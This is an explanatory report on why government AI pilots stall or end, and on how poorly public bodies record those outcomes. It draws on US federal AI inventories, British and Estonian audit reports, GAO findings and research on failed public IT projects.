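# Why government AI pilots stall, and what that shows about oversight of deployment

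## What a government AI pilot is and how it can end

A government AI pilot is a limited trial of an AI system in a public service. Staff use the system on real cases, usually in a few places for a few months, and the public body running the trial then decides whether to adopt the system fully. Hospitals have piloted software that helps read chest X-rays, and benefits departments have piloted models that pick out claims for checking. Most government AI work is still at an exploratory or pilot phase, according to *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

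A government AI pilot may stop because officials tested the system, found that it would hurt people and kept it from the public, which is what oversight of deployment is for. It may also stop because the money ran out. In both cases, outsiders see a system that is not in use. To tell the two apart, they need to know who decides at each stage of the pilot, on what evidence, and whether safety is a factor in the decision.

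### One tool, three stages

Suppose a benefits department pays several million people, and some of the payments are wrong because a claimant's circumstances have changed or because somebody lied. The department wants a model that scores each claim by how likely it is to contain an error, so that staff can check the highest-scoring claims first. Staff still decide whether any payment changes. In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a similar model to choose claims for review in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). The DWP says that staff will make all the decisions.

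The work starts with a proof of concept, a small technical test of whether the idea can work. In March 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which guides federal departments on technology, published advice on moving from this test to full use. *AI transition stages and dimensions*, a table in that advice, suggests using synthetic (made-up) data for the first step because real records carry privacy risks. For example, two analysts might spend eight weeks testing a model on 10,000 fictitious claims containing 500 planted errors, of which the model finds 350. That result is evidence that the software can learn a pattern, but not yet evidence about real claimants, because the analysts created the pattern themselves.

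The test affects nobody outside the team and costs little, so the head of the digital unit can approve it alone and pay for it from an innovation budget. Sometimes the department pays very little. Horton (2026), in *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*, describes a DWP official's plan for a casework assistant, which beat 251 other entries to win £50,000 of technical support from the company NTT DATA. Failure is normal at this stage, and the Australian agency tells departments to expect it. In *Context and principles*, the agency lists weak sponsorship and unclear ownership among the reasons why even feasible proofs of concept end up as "shelfware".

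The pilot comes next. Three offices use the tool for six months on 6,000 real claims, half picked by the model and half drawn at random. Costs rise because the tool now needs live personal data, security checks, staff training and a partial link to the department's legacy system, the old payments computer the service still depends on. The service pays for the pilot from its own budget for a fixed period. Legal duties also matter more once the tool is used on real people's claims. The senior official who runs the service makes the decision, advised by a board of lawyers, statisticians and office managers. Britain's National Audit Office, in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), recommends this kind of senior ownership and mixed oversight, as well as starting with small, low-risk uses.

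At the end of six months, the board should have information on the four things listed in the Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025): how the pilot ran in practice, evidence of promise, feasibility, and whether the pilot could be expanded. For the claims tool, suppose that reviewers found errors in 24% of the claims the model picked and in 8% of the random ones. Without the random half for comparison, the board would not know whether the model did better than random selection. Officials who follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026) would also have settled, while the pilot was still running, which performance thresholds the tool had to meet before full deployment and who had formally committed the funds.

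Production is normal, continuing use. The tool runs in every office, under a long contract paid for from the department's main budget, so more senior people decide whether to approve it. In Britain a Treasury minister approves the business case for a large programme. The department's accounting officer, its most senior official, who answers to Parliament for the spending, assesses whether the programme is lawful, proper, good value and feasible. In one such assessment the Department for Work and Pensions reported that a programme's costs would have to rise by 138%, or its benefits fall by 58%, before it stopped being worthwhile. A claims-scoring tool would probably be reviewed at this level only as a small part of a bigger programme, and none of the four tests deals directly with how the tool treats claimants.

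At this stage the tool handles many cases, so there is more evidence about it than before. Since 2021, DWP has used a model to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, the early payments that new claimants can ask for. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the department found the model about three times better at identifying fraud risk than random selection. DWP also found that the model referred too many non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over for review, but judged from its own measurements that continuing was reasonable and proportionate. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, in Civil Service World, reported that nearly five years after the launch, the department admitted the tool was not working as well as expected and needed retraining. The financial return had been minimal, but the tool remained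 in use.

### The endings

The best outcome for a pilot is scaling up, when its owner moves it into production. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026) reports that Rob Dale, who heads AI diagnostics at NHS England, told a podcast that AI now supports one in three chest X-rays in England, across 64 hospital trusts. The magazine made the podcast series with the consultancy KPMG, and Dale was describing a programme in his own field, so the figures are best taken as a measure of how widely the AI is used, not of how much patients gained.

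Some pilots get no decision at all. They stall, neither moving into production nor formally ending. Suppose the six months run out and nobody calls the board meeting. The claims tool keeps picking claims in three offices, and people who live nearby face a system that has become permanent while its safeguards are still the temporary ones. The National Audit Office counts "pilots drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls of piloting AI. Such drift is hard to see from outside. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) includes a form that federal agencies fill in for each AI use. The form has a field for the date a pilot started but none for the date it should finish.

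A department can also end a pilot because of its results. The National Audit Office treats quickly stopping projects that are not working as part of good innovation, in an article that became Civil Service World's *What can departments learn from DfT's encouraging progress on innovation?* The claims tool might be stopped because it did no better than chance, or because it caught plenty of errors but sent thousands of blameless older claimants through reviews, and only the second is a safety reason. Results can also mislead. The Australian Treasury warns that pilots may fail because of poor implementation even when the idea was sound, as would happen if staff in the three offices had never opened the list of scores.

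A pilot can also end for reasons unrelated to the tool's performance, such as a change of minister, a bad budget round or the end of the supplier's free support. Britain's Government Digital Service, in *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), found that many projects in a flagship group showed promise, but that taking them beyond pilots was slow and resource-intensive, and that teams had trouble producing early evidence of value. Without that evidence, a team has little to support a request for funding.

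Outsiders often cannot tell whether a pilot ended because of its results or because of money. The Independent reported that DWP had shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including A-cubed and Aigent, which summarised evidence for decision letters about a disability benefit. The department had presented both the previous November as examples of what AI could do for its staff. The government said that proofs of concept are short by design. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the prototypes failed, cost too much or lost a sponsor.

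The last possibility is full or partial cancellation after full deployment. DWP used to suspend Universal Credit payments automatically when its fraud detector flagged an account as suspicious. Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* reports that the department dropped the automatic suspensions but kept the detector in a smaller role.

From here on, a cancelled system is one whose owner decided to stop building or using it, at any stage. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, call this abandonment and do not treat it as good or bad in itself. It is a benefit when it prevents a system that does not work or is unethical, and a loss when practical obstacles stop a well-designed system.

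### Why audit offices matter here

Departments seldom announce the end of AI pilots whose launch they announced. When the OECD tried to follow up on AI uses from its own earlier publications, it found few updated reports on how pilots had turned out. To find out whether a system was still running, researchers mostly had to look for a working product, a press release or a news story.

An audit office is the independent body that examines a government's spending and performance for parliament, and it can look beyond what a department chooses to publish. In Britain the National Audit Office audits every department's accounts and reports on whether the money was well spent. In its *Work and Pensions overview 2023-24* (2024), it says its "unique access rights" enable it to investigate. *INTOSAI publications related to SAI Independence*, from IDI, the training arm of the world association of audit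 offices, sets out international principles that include legal protection for the head of the office, unrestricted access to information, and a right and obligation to report. In the association's edition of the *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration* (2009), its chairman attributes the credibility of audit findings to freedom from political and financial barriers and to public access to the results.

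Auditors can see a pilot's business case, its evaluation and the minutes of the meeting where it was ended. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026), for instance, covers the department's appetite for risk and its evaluation methods, and includes six detailed examples. The auditors found useful experiments and sound methods for testing ideas before scaling them, but the department applied good practice inconsistently and did not share lessons well enough.

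Six examples cannot establish a rate, however. The National Audit Office cautions in its AI guide that its examples illustrate themes and do not cover everything. Auditors who focus on large spending will also tend to pass over a £50,000 proof of concept. In *The NAO's AI strategy*, the office promises independent assurance over public bodies' use of AI, which may bring more projects into its reports. For now, those reports are much better evidence of how and why particular projects stopped than of how often projects stop.

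### Safety gates and their two errors

A safety gate is a decision point that a system may pass only if evidence shows its risks are acceptable. A budget meeting that ends a dangerous pilot for lack of money is not a safety gate, because the same meeting would have approved the pilot in a year with more funding. The Australian agency's two decisions, on whether an idea has merit and whether to scale it, are safety gates only if the assurance work the agency expects alongside them can block a system.

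A gate can fail in two ways. A missed harm is a harmful system that the gate lets through, such as a claims tool that goes national and leaves older people without their payments during long reviews. A needless stop is a sound and useful system that the gate, or anything else, stops. For a given amount of evidence, a stricter threshold means fewer missed harms but more needless stops. Better evidence, such as a larger random comparison group, can reduce both. Missed harms lead to complaints and sometimes lawsuits, but nobody connects the overpayments that follow a needless stop with a tool they never had.

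Suppose that a government runs 100 pilots, and that 20 of them would cause serious harm in full use. It stops 80 for reasons unrelated to harm, such as lapsed contracts, shifting priorities or messy data. These reasons stop harmful and harmless pilots at the same rate, so about 16 of the 20 harmful ones end, along with 64 of the 80 harmless ones. On average, 4 of the 20 survivors are harmful, though chance could easily leave 2 or 6. That average is 20%, the same share the government started with. The public benefits from facing fewer harmful systems than if all 100 had gone ahead, but a citizen who encounters one of the surviving systems is just as likely to encounter a harmful one.

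The arithmetic holds for any numbers. Let *p* be the share of harmful pilots at the start, *h* the rate at which harmful pilots stop, and *s* the rate at which harmless ones stop. The harmful share among the survivors is then

*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)].

When *h* equals *s*, the stop rates cancel and *p* is left, whether the government stops 8 pilots or 80. The share falls only when *h* is greater than *s*. Here are four ways in which the same 100 pilots might fare:

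| How the stops fall | Harmful pilots stopped (of 20) | Harmless pilots stopped (of 80) | Survivors | Harmful survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of harm | 16 | 64 | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| More often on harmful pilots | 19 | 61 | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Less often on harmful pilots | 12 | 68 | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Through a fairly accurate safety gate alone | 18 | 8 | 74 | 2 (about 3%) |

The first three rows have the same number of stops, so a newspaper that only counted stops would report them identically. But in the third row the survivors are twice as dangerous as the original batch. This could happen in practice, because a fraud model that promises savings might find money more easily than a harmless tool that helps people fill in forms, and so outlast it. The opposite could also happen, since poor records probably hamper systems that run on personal data more than systems that tidy up meeting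 notes, and the systems that use personal data can usually do more damage. Whether practical obstacles stop more of the dangerous pilots, more of the harmless ones, or both equally is an empirical question.

In the fourth row, the gate stops only 26 pilots, and the harmful share of the remaining 74 is lower than in any other row. If money then ran short and the government dropped 54 of those 74 at random, the harmful share would stay at about 3%, because a random cut does not screen for harm. But if half of the harmless pilots were useful, the gate would needlessly stop about 4 useful pilots, and the budget cut would stop about 26 more.

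## How many pilots stop and what is recorded about them

Working out how often AI pilots stop requires knowing how many began and how many ended, and governments rarely publish both numbers. The United States comes closest. Its agencies must list their AI uses every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, combines the lists into one public inventory. Each entry describes one use case, such as a model that sorts benefit claims, and gives its stage as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired.

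### The American inventory

Agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' online register built from OMB's file, counts 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. The other 338 entries have none of these four stages. On this count, pilots make up 12% of the inventory and retired uses 9%.

The 9% figure is too low as a yearly stop rate. OMB's rules define a retired use as one that the agency listed the year before and has since discontinued, so a use listed for the first time cannot count as retired. It is fairer to compare the 314 retired uses with the previous year's list. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) found 2,133 entries for 2024 in OMB's file, which makes the rate 15%. At least 21 of the 314 were already labeled retired in 2024, and leaving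 them out lowers the rate to about 14%.

Even the 2024 total differs between sources. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which fits the larger total of 2,133. Part of the rise reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to list research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

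The 338 entries without a stage also distort the counts. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the uses have been "deployed or piloted", but the deployed and pilot entries total only 1,480. The 1,818 figure is exactly the total minus the pre-deployment and retired entries, so it includes every entry without a stage as a running system. Brookings leaves such entries out and finds that nearly 60% of the remaining uses are still in pre-deployment or pilot.

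Some pilots do not appear in the inventory, which leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. Agencies can also report common commercial tools, such as software that drafts documents or summarises meetings, by confirming on a separate form that they use them. An office that tries a drafting assistant for three months and drops it may therefore leave no entry for the trial or its end.

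### What became of the 2024 pilots

Readers cannot tell from a single year's inventory how many retired uses were pilots. The retired label covers both a tool that an agency ran for ten years and an idea that never left development, and OMB's form has no question about the stage a retired use had reached.

Das and colleagues got round this by linking each agency's 2024 entries to its 2025 entries. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, so they began with titles that were identical or nearly so, which produced 1,162 links. They then scored the remaining possible pairs for similarity, giving the title a weight of 0.72, the description 0.20 and the name of the bureau 0.08. An algorithm chose the best one-to-one pairing, and the first author checked the 186 pairs that passed a minimum score and accepted 170. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" went through as the same system,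 for instance, while "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" did not. The result was 1,332 uses with a stage for both years:

| Stage in 2024 | Total | Pre-deployment in 2025 | Pilot in 2025 | Deployed in 2025 | Retired in 2025 | Unknown in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 543 | 269 | 51 | 75 | 128 | 20 |
| Pilot | 171 | 21 | 62 | 51 | 29 | 8 |
| Deployed | 584 | 16 | 5 | 450 | 80 | 33 |

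The table omits 34 uses that agencies had already retired in 2024 or whose stage that year was unclear.

Of the 171 pilots, agencies had deployed 51 a year later and retired 29. Another 62 were still pilots. Some of those probably needed more than a year to produce useful results, and others have probably stalled, but the form has no label for a stalled pilot, so the entries look the same. The 21 pilots that went back to pre-deployment are just as hard to interpret. An agency may have returned a tool to its developers for repair, or a different official may have filled in the form.

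Agencies retired more uses before the pilot stage than during it. More than half of the retirements in the table, 128 of 237, were of pre-deployment uses, which the agencies described as still in development or purchase. Another 80 were of deployed systems and 29 were of pilots. The yearly retirement rate was 24% for pre-deployment uses, 17% for pilots and 14% for deployed systems. With only 171 pilots, the gap between 17% and 14% could easily be due to chance. Officials who end a system before the pilot stage may have test results, but they do not yet have evidence of how it affects the public in normal use.

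These data could help show whether harmful systems stop more often than harmless ones. Agencies must say whether a use is high-impact AI, the US government's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The label indicates how much damage a system could do, which is a rough substitute for knowing whether the system does any. But Das and colleagues tabulate changes of stage and changes of impact label separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether agencies retired high-impact uses at a higher rate than other uses.

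### One set of pilots, three stop rates

The same 171 pilots can support very different headlines:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots retired within a year, out of all pilots | 29 of 171 | 17% |
| Pilots retired, out of those either deployed or retired | 29 of 80 | 36% |
| Pilots not deployed after a year, out of all pilots | 120 of 171 | 70% |

The differences come from the 91 pilots with no final outcome, of which 62 continued, 21 went back and 8 have an unknown stage. The 17% rate counts all of them as survivors and the 70% rate counts all of them as failures, so the final stop rate for the whole group will fall somewhere from 17% to 70%, depending on how many of them agencies eventually deploy or retire. Narrowing that range much will take another year or two of entries.

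Leaving out unfinished pilots, as the 36% rate does, creates its own bias, because a government that lets most of its pilots stall could get the same rate as one that decides every case promptly. The rate is also unreliable if one kind of decision takes longer than the other. For example, if a department drops a poor tool within weeks but needs two years to buy a good one, an early count would make pilots look less successful than they are.

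The underlying numbers have weaknesses too. OMB's 2024 form had no "pilot" stage, so Das and colleagues used "Implementation and Assessment" instead. Some systems in that stage may already have been moving into full service, which would inflate the count of 51 successes. They also found no match for 801 of the 2,133 entries from 2024. An agency might have renamed or merged those uses, moved them to another bureau, or deleted a cancelled one without marking it as retired. A successful pilot renamed at launch would go unmatched as well, so the true stop rate could be higher or lower than the reported one. The year was unusual, because a new administration took office in January 2025 and cut the federal workforce, including some technical staff.

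The high failure percentages for AI projects in reports by consultancies and technology analysts are weaker evidence still. The US data include a list of projects, a definition of each stage and a stated matching method. A consultant's percentage often has none of these, so readers cannot tell whether "failure" means that a client cancelled the project, that it missed a profit target, or that it was unfinished on the day of the survey. An analyst who wanted an alarming number could truthfully write that 70% of federal AI pilots had failed to reach deployment after a year. Survey respondents are also usually companies that agreed to take part, and their reasons for stopping may differ from a ministry's. A firm that sells help with AI projects also gains from a frightening figure. A particular percentage may still be correct, but a reader needs to know the definition, the sample and the treatment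 of unfinished projects before using it.

### Counts from Estonia and Britain

Estonia's ministry responsible for digital affairs keeps a public list of more than 130 AI solutions. The National Audit Office of Estonia, in *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025), found that the ministry had not updated the list for two to three years. The auditors sent a questionnaire to 58 organisations. Of the 48 that replied, 20 had developed AI solutions, and fewer than 30 of those solutions were in active use, less than a quarter of the number on the ministry's list.

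Subtracting 30 from 130 does not give the number of Estonian projects that stopped, because the two counts cover different bodies. The list includes projects from 53 organisations, 18 of which are not public authorities, while the questionnaire went to ministries and other major bodies, ten of which did not answer. The list also mixes one-off products, work in progress and systems that their owners have already switched off, and specialists told the auditors that several entries were not AI. The figure of 30 is also uncertain. One passage in the overview describes about 30 solutions in active use, while another refers to about 30 solutions in all, most of them still in testing. If the second is right, very few were in full service.

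Britain's National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in 2023, when AI was much less common in government, for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of those that replied, 37% had deployed AI, with 74 use cases between them. According to Horton (2024), in *AI not widely used in government*, 87 bodies took part and those with AI typically had one or two uses each. The survey also found that 70% were piloting or planning AI, including some that had already deployed it, with a median of four uses under exploration. Bodies were clearly exploring more uses than they had deployed, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show what became of the trials. Comparing deployed uses with those under exploration does not give a success rate either, because most of the uses under exploration had not had time to succeed or fail.

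Newer British figures mostly measure adoption. *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*, an article on the trade website Compare the Cloud, reports that 63% of departments have a formal AI strategy, up from 35% in 2025. A department with a strategy may still have abandoned many pilots.

Britain's nearest equivalent to a stop rate comes from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds and tests AI tools for departments. Its director, Laura Gilbert, said in December 2024 that the team had tested 57 projects and that 11 of them, or 19%, were moving on to various stages of scaling and testing, according to Tech Monitor. The share that reached normal use was probably lower, because some of the 11 were still in testing. The other 46 did not necessarily fail, since some may have continued in another form. An incubator also exists to try many ideas cheaply, so if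 most of its projects went on to full service, it would probably be choosing ideas that were too safe.

*Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'* (Booth, 2025) reported in The Guardian that the DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, a figure drawn from replies to freedom of information requests. The Independent's account, *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025), took its facts from The Guardian. The public has no firm figure for how many prototypes the department tried, so it can't work out what share was dropped. Six would be most of eight but only a tenth of sixty.

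One of the dropped prototypes, A-cubed, was meant to summarise rules and policy quickly so that jobcentre staff could advise people looking for work. The Guardian's headline calls the dropped projects pilots, while the department's annual report had presented both A-cubed and Aigent, the disability-benefit tool, as successful proofs of concept. Counting short technical tests as failed pilots overstates how often pilots fail.

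Booth reports that officials had admitted internally that making AI systems "scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested" was a challenge. Only the last two bear much on safety, so the remark is not enough to determine why any particular prototype ended. The blog post *DWP AI* points out that there is very little public information about the department's AI and that the stories emerged only through freedom of information requests. At the time, according to Tech Monitor, none of the department's ongoing AI projects appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

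### What staff write down when a project ends

Even inside government, staff may keep no record of why a tool was dropped. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The agencies were the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials who ran the purchases. Staff at all four agencies said they did not systematically record lessons, because no policy required it. The auditors found that some policies described lessons learned as valuable, but none formally required staff to record them.

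The best-documented stopped pilot in the sample is SoKAT, a suicide prevention tool for veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs hired a company to build software that searched veterans' written survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, so that crisis responders could follow up. The department retired SoKAT in January 2023, before it entered production. Officials told GAO that it had not improved enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost.

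If that account is accurate, the department used the pilot as intended, comparing a new tool with what it already had and stopping when the gain was too small. The reason was value for money, so the decision does not show that a safety gate worked, even though the tool dealt with a subject as sensitive as suicide. Staff recorded no lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Those teams could have used basic facts, such as how many at-risk veterans SoKAT found that existing methods had missed, and how many of its alerts were false. The public explanation rests on what officials told auditors, whose work began 21 months after the department retired the tool. Without a record from the time, nobody outside the department can check whether cost was the whole reason.

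In the other detailed case, staff kept using the tool. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, used a model that estimated damage to buildings from aerial photographs after natural disasters. Its officials found that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier how to improve the model but did not document this advice. FEMA then chose to continue with the supplier for another 12 months.

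This gap in the record could hurt people, because disaster staff elsewhere could use the same contract without knowing about either weakness. For example, a team in another state might rely on the model after a flood in an area with many mobile homes and few buildings like those in the training images. If the model's results for those homes were wrong, the team might send inspectors to the wrong streets, and it would have had no written warning to check the results by hand. In February 2026, Homeland Security officials told GAO that FEMA had retired the tool. GAO gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the known weaknesses contributed.

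A third purchase, a generative AI tool that helped FEMA draft local plans for reducing disaster damage, had also ended by then. Three retirements out of 13 is 23%, but that rate can't be generalized to federal AI as a whole. GAO chose the purchases to cover different technologies, contract types and phases, including the end of a system's life, so it may have picked more ended projects than a random sample would include. The sample is much better evidence of missing records. Four agencies had no requirement to keep them, including two that GAO chose because their AI purchasing was relatively mature.

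All four agencies agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to finish by July 2026. Agencies are supposed to add lessons to a shared online library run by the General Services Administration. The recommendation covers only purchases, so an in-house pilot could still end without adding anything to the library. Agencies build many tools themselves, and Brookings found that in-house and contracted development were about equally common among uses not yet deployed.

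### How the public record fades

OMB's inventory does not make up for these missing records. The form has no question about why an agency retired a use. Its questions on testing, impact assessment and independent review apply only to high-impact systems that are fully deployed, so a high-impact pilot can begin and end without the agency reporting whether it tested for harm. An agency must list a retired use for one more year and may then leave it out. Following a pilot from one year to the next is harder because agencies may remove identification numbers from the lists they publish, and 704 entries in the combined 2025 file had none.

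Information about systems that are still running can also disappear. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' medical conditions and social history, and listed race or ethnicity, sex and age among the characteristics the model used. In 2025, it left those answers blank. Das and colleagues found no sign that the system had changed. They also found that 44 of the 272 uses that agencies had rated as affecting rights or safety in 2024 had lost the equivalent "high-impact" label a year later, often without a reason specific to the system. A researcher who compared only the high-impact lists might mistake some of these systems for cancelled ones.

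The combined file also does not reflect decisions made after OMB published it in April 2026. In July, Homeland Security updated its own list and retired four uses, including Hurricane Score, which the department had described as one factor among many in managing individual cases. Officials had acknowledged that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person, so its retirement matters for judging oversight, but the April file does not show it.

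In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that government had no systematic way to collect and share what departments learned from their pilots. The committee also found few examples of successful adoption at scale, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The two problems may be connected, since a department that cannot learn why another's pilot stopped may run the same pilot again.

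The government has responded by publicising selected projects. In December 2025, a member of Parliament asked what had succeeded or failed in departmental pilots. The minister cited the Prime Minister's Exemplars programme, which is supposed to share what works and what does not, and the AI Knowledge Hub, a public collection of use cases, guidance and prompts (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Both could help teams looking for a model to copy. But the Exemplars programme takes pilots that officials already consider promising, so its lessons will come mostly from projects with strong backing and could easily leave out a tool like A-cubed, which was dropped after a short test.

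The 2026 correspondence shows little sign of progress on the committee's specific complaint. In May, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI in government, wrote to the committee about six of its recommendations. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of that letter, lists updates on old computer systems, skills, purchasing and digital leadership, with five of the six deadlines moved back to between September and December 2026. The recommendation on pilots is not among the six, perhaps because the department regarded it as finished or because its deadline had not moved. The next letter, dated 14 July and published as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), concerns the recommendation on skills. The National Audit Office's criticism in October of how the DWP shares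 lessons suggests the problem remains.

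## What research on failed public IT projects explains

Officials record too little about most AI pilots for anyone to work out why they ended. Auditors and academics know more about why older public IT projects failed, including registers, payroll systems and benefit systems, because those failures were expensive and sometimes led to official inquiries. Governments usually planned to put these systems into full service from the start, so not all of what they learned may apply to pilots. But the findings help predict what will go wrong with a pilot, and whether the people running it are likely to notice and stop.

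### Systems that do not fit the office

A system can do what its designers intended and still fail because the office using it works differently than they assumed. Heeks (2003), in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, called this mismatch a design-reality gap and argued that oversized gaps explain why most e-government projects in developing countries fail. The model covers seven dimensions: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management, and other resources such as time and money. An assessor scores the gap on each from 0 to 10, and a high total means the design or the office should change before the project continues.

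The claims-scoring tool could fail in this way even if its scores were accurate. Its designers might assume that staff have 20 minutes to check each claim, when staff in a busy office have five. Reviewers would then rush and miss errors, or stop opening the list. The proof of concept could not have revealed this because no office took part.

Heeks estimated that 35% of these projects were total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014), a book chapter, quotes the figures with their definitions. A total failure is a system that was never put into use or was abandoned immediately. A partial failure missed major goals or had significant undesirable outcomes. A pilot that officials ended because it was hurting people could therefore count as a total failure, so a high failure rate can include some good decisions to stop.

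The percentages are rough. A briefing from the University of Manchester, where Heeks works, calls another Heeks figure, that up to 80% of public sector IT applications fail, a "guesstimate". A project's classification can also change with time. Another Manchester briefing, *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, classed the £12.4 billion National Programme for IT in Britain's health service as a partial failure, but said people might call it a success some years later.

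A later World Bank paper, *Has e-government improved governance?*, found that almost a third of about 530 e-government projects the bank had funded over twenty years were unsatisfactory, a worse record than its typical project. That is well below 85%, but the bank evaluated its own projects, and "unsatisfactory" is probably a narrower category than Heeks's partial failure. Projects did better in countries with stronger public institutions, even after allowing for income, which fits the idea that the receiving office matters as much as the software.

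Reviews of case studies also support Heeks, though less strongly than they seem to. Nzuza and Siebörger (2025), in *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects*, analysed 20 articles and found that poor understanding of local conditions tended to make other problems worse. They left out health and education, where governments run many of their trials. Kissaka, an engineer at the University of Dar es Salaam, applied the design-reality model to published e-government failures and counted 18 causal factors and 181 root causes. With a list that long, an analyst can find a gap to explain any failure afterwards. A better test would be to score projects at the start and check later whether those with the widest gaps failed more often.

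### Shared optimism

Optimism may help explain why poor fit, though common, is not noticed before the money is spent. In *The Four Enthusiasms of ICT Failure, Problems of Control*, a 2007 conference paper, Goldfinch argues that everyone involved in a purchase has a reason to be hopeful. Public officials overrate what computers can do for government, which Goldfinch calls idolisation. Technical staff see better technology as the remedy for practical problems (technophilia). Suppliers' staff talk up their products (lomanism, after the salesman in Arthur Miller's play), and managers and consultants take up the newest management fashion (managerial faddism).

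These enthusiasms reinforce each other. The officials who decide what to buy are often the ones who proposed the project, so a supplier who warns them that their expectations are too high may lose the contract to one who doesn't. Colleagues can dismiss a doubter as negative. Once work begins, managers struggle to tell how it is going, because software is intangible and the developers know more than the people supervising them. Staff dislike reporting bad news, and Goldfinch describes many progress and audit reports as "largely exercises in hope and fantasy".

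The paper is marked as work in progress and does not test the model. Goldfinch proposed to test it by comparing INCIS, a failed computer system for New Zealand's police, with an apparently successful land-information system. Successful projects have enthusiastic officials and sales staff too, so someone who studied only failures could not tell whether the four enthusiasms caused the failures.

Goldfinch advises pessimism, especially about large projects. A press release for Goldfinch's book with Robin Gauld, carried by the news site Scoop as *Failure to Learn from E-Government Mistakes* (2006), said that large projects generally fail and that governments should avoid them if possible. Later cases look similar. *Adapting for Inertia*, a book on large government software projects in Australia and New Zealand, covers Novopay, a school payroll project that led to a ministerial inquiry. More recently,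 UN Development Programme staff wrote in Global Government Forum's *UN pinpoints six 'fault lines' hindering government digital transformation* that many governments struggle to resist "quick fixes, better technology and AI magic". These are further examples of enthusiasm, but they don't show how often it leads to failure.

### A few extreme overruns

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that the typical IT project did not go over budget, which is some evidence against the idea that officials, developers and suppliers are all too optimistic about cost. The study covered 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US federal agencies and the rest from firms. For the 4,677 projects where actual cost could be compared with the estimate, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and overruns and underruns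 were about equally common. The mean ratio was 1.8, and for public sector projects it was 2.1.

The mean is so much higher because a small share of projects went wildly over. Above twice the estimate, the ratios follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. For a project that costs *x* times its estimate, the fitted curve is

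*p*(*x*) = 0.65 (*x*/2)^−2.3, for *x* > 2.

A project that has already cost twice its estimate has a (*x*/2)^−1.3 chance of exceeding *x* times the estimate, which is about 41% for four times and 5% for twenty times. The 495 projects in this tail made up about 11% of those with cost data. According to the curve, they cost an average of 8.7 times their estimates, so about a tenth of the projects account for roughly half of the overall mean.

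A department's own experience is therefore a poor guide to the risk. On these figures, about one project in 190 costs more than twenty times its estimate, so a department that has completed 30 projects has an 85% chance of never having had one. Its managers could sincerely believe that a project's cost will at worst double.

The data complicate the advice to avoid large projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the projects into three groups by estimated cost and found no significant difference in how extreme the overruns were. The largest overrun ratio came from a workflow project estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Since half the projects had estimates below about $700,000, the top group probably includes many that Goldfinch would not call large. Small projects can overrun just as badly in proportion to their budgets, but a department can absorb the loss.

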